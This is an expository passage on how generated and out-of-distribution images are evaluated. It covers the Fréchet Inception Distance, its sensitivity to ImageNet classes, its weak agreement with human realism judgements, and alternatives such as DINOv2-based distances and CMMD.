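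*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the lost evidence of novelty to the classifier's final weights. A small weight reduces a feature's influence on a class score, which helps to tell known classes apart but can hide evidence that the image belongs to none of them. The paper's detector compares features before and after this weighting, and it clearly outperformed earlier methods on several architectures. Penultimate-layer features may therefore contain signs of novelty that are missing from the class scores.

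Images from an unfamiliar category may not form a compact group either, as Ponde and colleagues found with photographs of rangoli, so a detector may catch some and miss others. The best networks still have low error rates. A network trained on a thousand classes must learn many more distinctions than one trained on three, and some of these happen to separate new categories too. A large distance is reasonable evidence that an image is unusual for the network, but a small one is poor evidence that the image belongs to a familiar category.

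### The Fréchet Inception Distance

For generated images, the usual measure compares two whole sets of pictures. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It takes features from Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, after the network has averaged its last activation maps. Each image becomes a vector of 2,048 numbers. If the generated images have mean vector *m* and covariance *C*, and the real ones have *m*ᵣ and *C*ᵣ, then

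FID = ‖m − mᵣ‖² + Tr( C + Cᵣ − 2(C Cᵣ)^½ )

Lower is better. The first term is the squared Euclidean distance between the average generated image and the average real one. The second compares how the images vary around those averages; Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With a single unit, the formula becomes

FID = (m − mᵣ)² + (s − sᵣ)²

where *s* and *sᵣ* are the standard deviations. Suppose a dog unit has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 over real photographs. A generator that makes nearly the same dog every time might match the mean but have a standard deviation of 0.2, for an FID of 0.64. One that makes all its dogs too prominent, with a mean of 4 and the right variation, has an FID of 1. With many units, the second term also rises if the generator gets the combinations wrong, such as by putting most of its dogs in snow.

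FID uses only averages and covariances. If half of the real images activate the dog unit at 2 and half at 4, a generator whose values cluster around 3 with the same standard deviation gets a perfect score. Like Euclidean distance, FID stays the same when the layer is rotated, so it does not depend on labelled units.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging CelebA face photographs with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and scattered black and white pixels, and by replacing some faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose with the amount of damage or replacement in all six tests, though only the ImageNet replacement clearly changed what the pictures showed. FID also needs many images, because it estimates a covariance for every pair of 2,048 features. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found that FID clearly separated synthetic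 from real ImageNet pictures only with more than 2,000 images.

### How ImageNet's classes affect FID

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) examined which parts of a picture influence FID. For generated portraits, the most influential regions were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no class for faces or people, so the features responded to things like seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards. For generated cats, which do have ImageNet classes, the animal itself had more influence on FID.

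They then tried to lower FID without improving any image. They generated 250,000 images, adjusted a weight for each to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 images using the weights as probabilities. The table shows how much the distance fell in the features used for this selection and in those of three other networks. SwAV is a network trained without class labels.

| Generated images | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 classifier | SwAV | CLIP |
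|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | −66% | −37% | −13% | −4% |
| Cats | −63% | −42% | −9% | −11% |
| Places | −72% | −39% | −17% | −11% |

Obvious flaws were about equally common in the pictures with high and low weights. The distance measured with Inception-v3 was bound to fall most, because the selection targeted it directly. But ResNet-50 played no part in the selection, and its distance still fell much more than those of SwAV and CLIP. The two classifiers are evidently both sensitive to ImageNet's categories. CLIP's distance can respond to better pictures, since it fell by about 40% in another comparison where the pictures did improve.

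The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) also uses Inception features but does not assume that they are normally distributed. The selected images made its scores just as misleading, so the weakness lies mainly in the features rather than the formula.

A generator can also get a misleadingly good FID by accident. Projected FastGAN, which was trained with help from an ImageNet classifier, had about the same FID on faces as StyleGAN2, an older generator, but its images were visibly more distorted. When the distance was computed with CLIP features instead, StyleGAN2 correctly scored better. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following one generator's training, but less so for comparing generators with different designs or training.

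### Agreement with human raters

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023), more than 1,000 people gave 207,000 judgements on images from 41 generators. They saw one image at a time and said whether it was real or generated. The paper measures the realism of a generator's images by how often people mistook them for real ones.

Outside CIFAR-10, no common measure based on Inception features correlated strongly with these judgements. People generally found images from diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in many small steps, the most realistic. FID often gave better scores to images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A lack of variety in the diffusion models' images did not explain the disagreement.

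Stein and colleagues varied both the network and the distance formula. The Fréchet distance, a version corrected for sample size, and the kernel distance used by KID ranked the generators almost identically when computed from the same features, but changing the network made a large difference. Distances computed from the features of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels on a large and varied collection of images, matched human judgments much better than those from Inception-v3, as did distances from a large version of CLIP. They recommended replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2 in all such measures.

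The comparison does not show that convolution was at fault, because the self-supervised convolutional networks were ResNet-50s, while DINOv2 and CLIP were larger transformers trained on much more data. Training without labels is not enough for good results either. SwAV did relatively poorly, although it had resisted Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' selection trick. SimCLRv2, another self-supervised network in the study, showed almost no correlation with human judgements on any measure, according to *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026).

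Distances between the features of a masked autoencoder, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, also matched people's judgments of how real the pictures looked far better than Inception distances did. The autoencoder's features mostly reflect textures and shapes and group images less by the objects in them. As with LPIPS, a distance can therefore match people's judgments without measuring similarity in meaning.

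### What evaluators use in 2025 and 2026

FID is still widely used. *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026) evaluates a new ImageNet generator with FID and other established scores. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) uses DINOv2 for most of its measures but includes the Inception version of FID because the field expects it. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports both Inception and DINOv2 measures.

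*GPIC* (2026), a large image collection for training and testing generators, uses the DINOv2 version as its main measure because FID on ImageNet no longer separates the best models well. The figures in the table, from *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026), show this problem. The last two generators listed were trained to optimize a version of FID.

| Generator | FID with Inception-v3 | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 |
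|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 6.67 | 743 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318 |
| JiT-H | 0.39 | 124 |
| pMF-H | 0.39 | 68 |

JiT-H and pMF-H tie on FID, but in DINOv2's features one model's images are nearly twice as far from real images as the other's. Both distances use the same formula, so the disagreement must come from the features.

Some evaluators change the formula as well. CMMD uses CLIP features and a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares similarities within each set of images with similarities between the sets:

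MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here *x* and *x′* are real images, *y* and *y′* are generated ones, and *k* measures how similar two feature vectors are. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) notes that this distance does not require features to be normally distributed and can be estimated without systematic error from sample size. It can detect the generator whose images give dog-unit values clustered around 3 when the values for real images are split between 2 and 4, if *k* is sensitive to the difference.

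DINOv2 distances may become less reliable for scoring generated images now that researchers build generators on DINOv2 features. GPIC strongly discourages training on those features or on the distance itself, and requires anyone who does so to disclose it. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) encountered this problem with SeFi-Image, a generator that works in a space built on DINOv2. On one set of captions, the paper's new method had the best DINOv2 distance for that generator, but two alternatives did better on CMMD. The paper treats CMMD as the more independent measure in this case because it uses CLIP features, which had no part in building the space.
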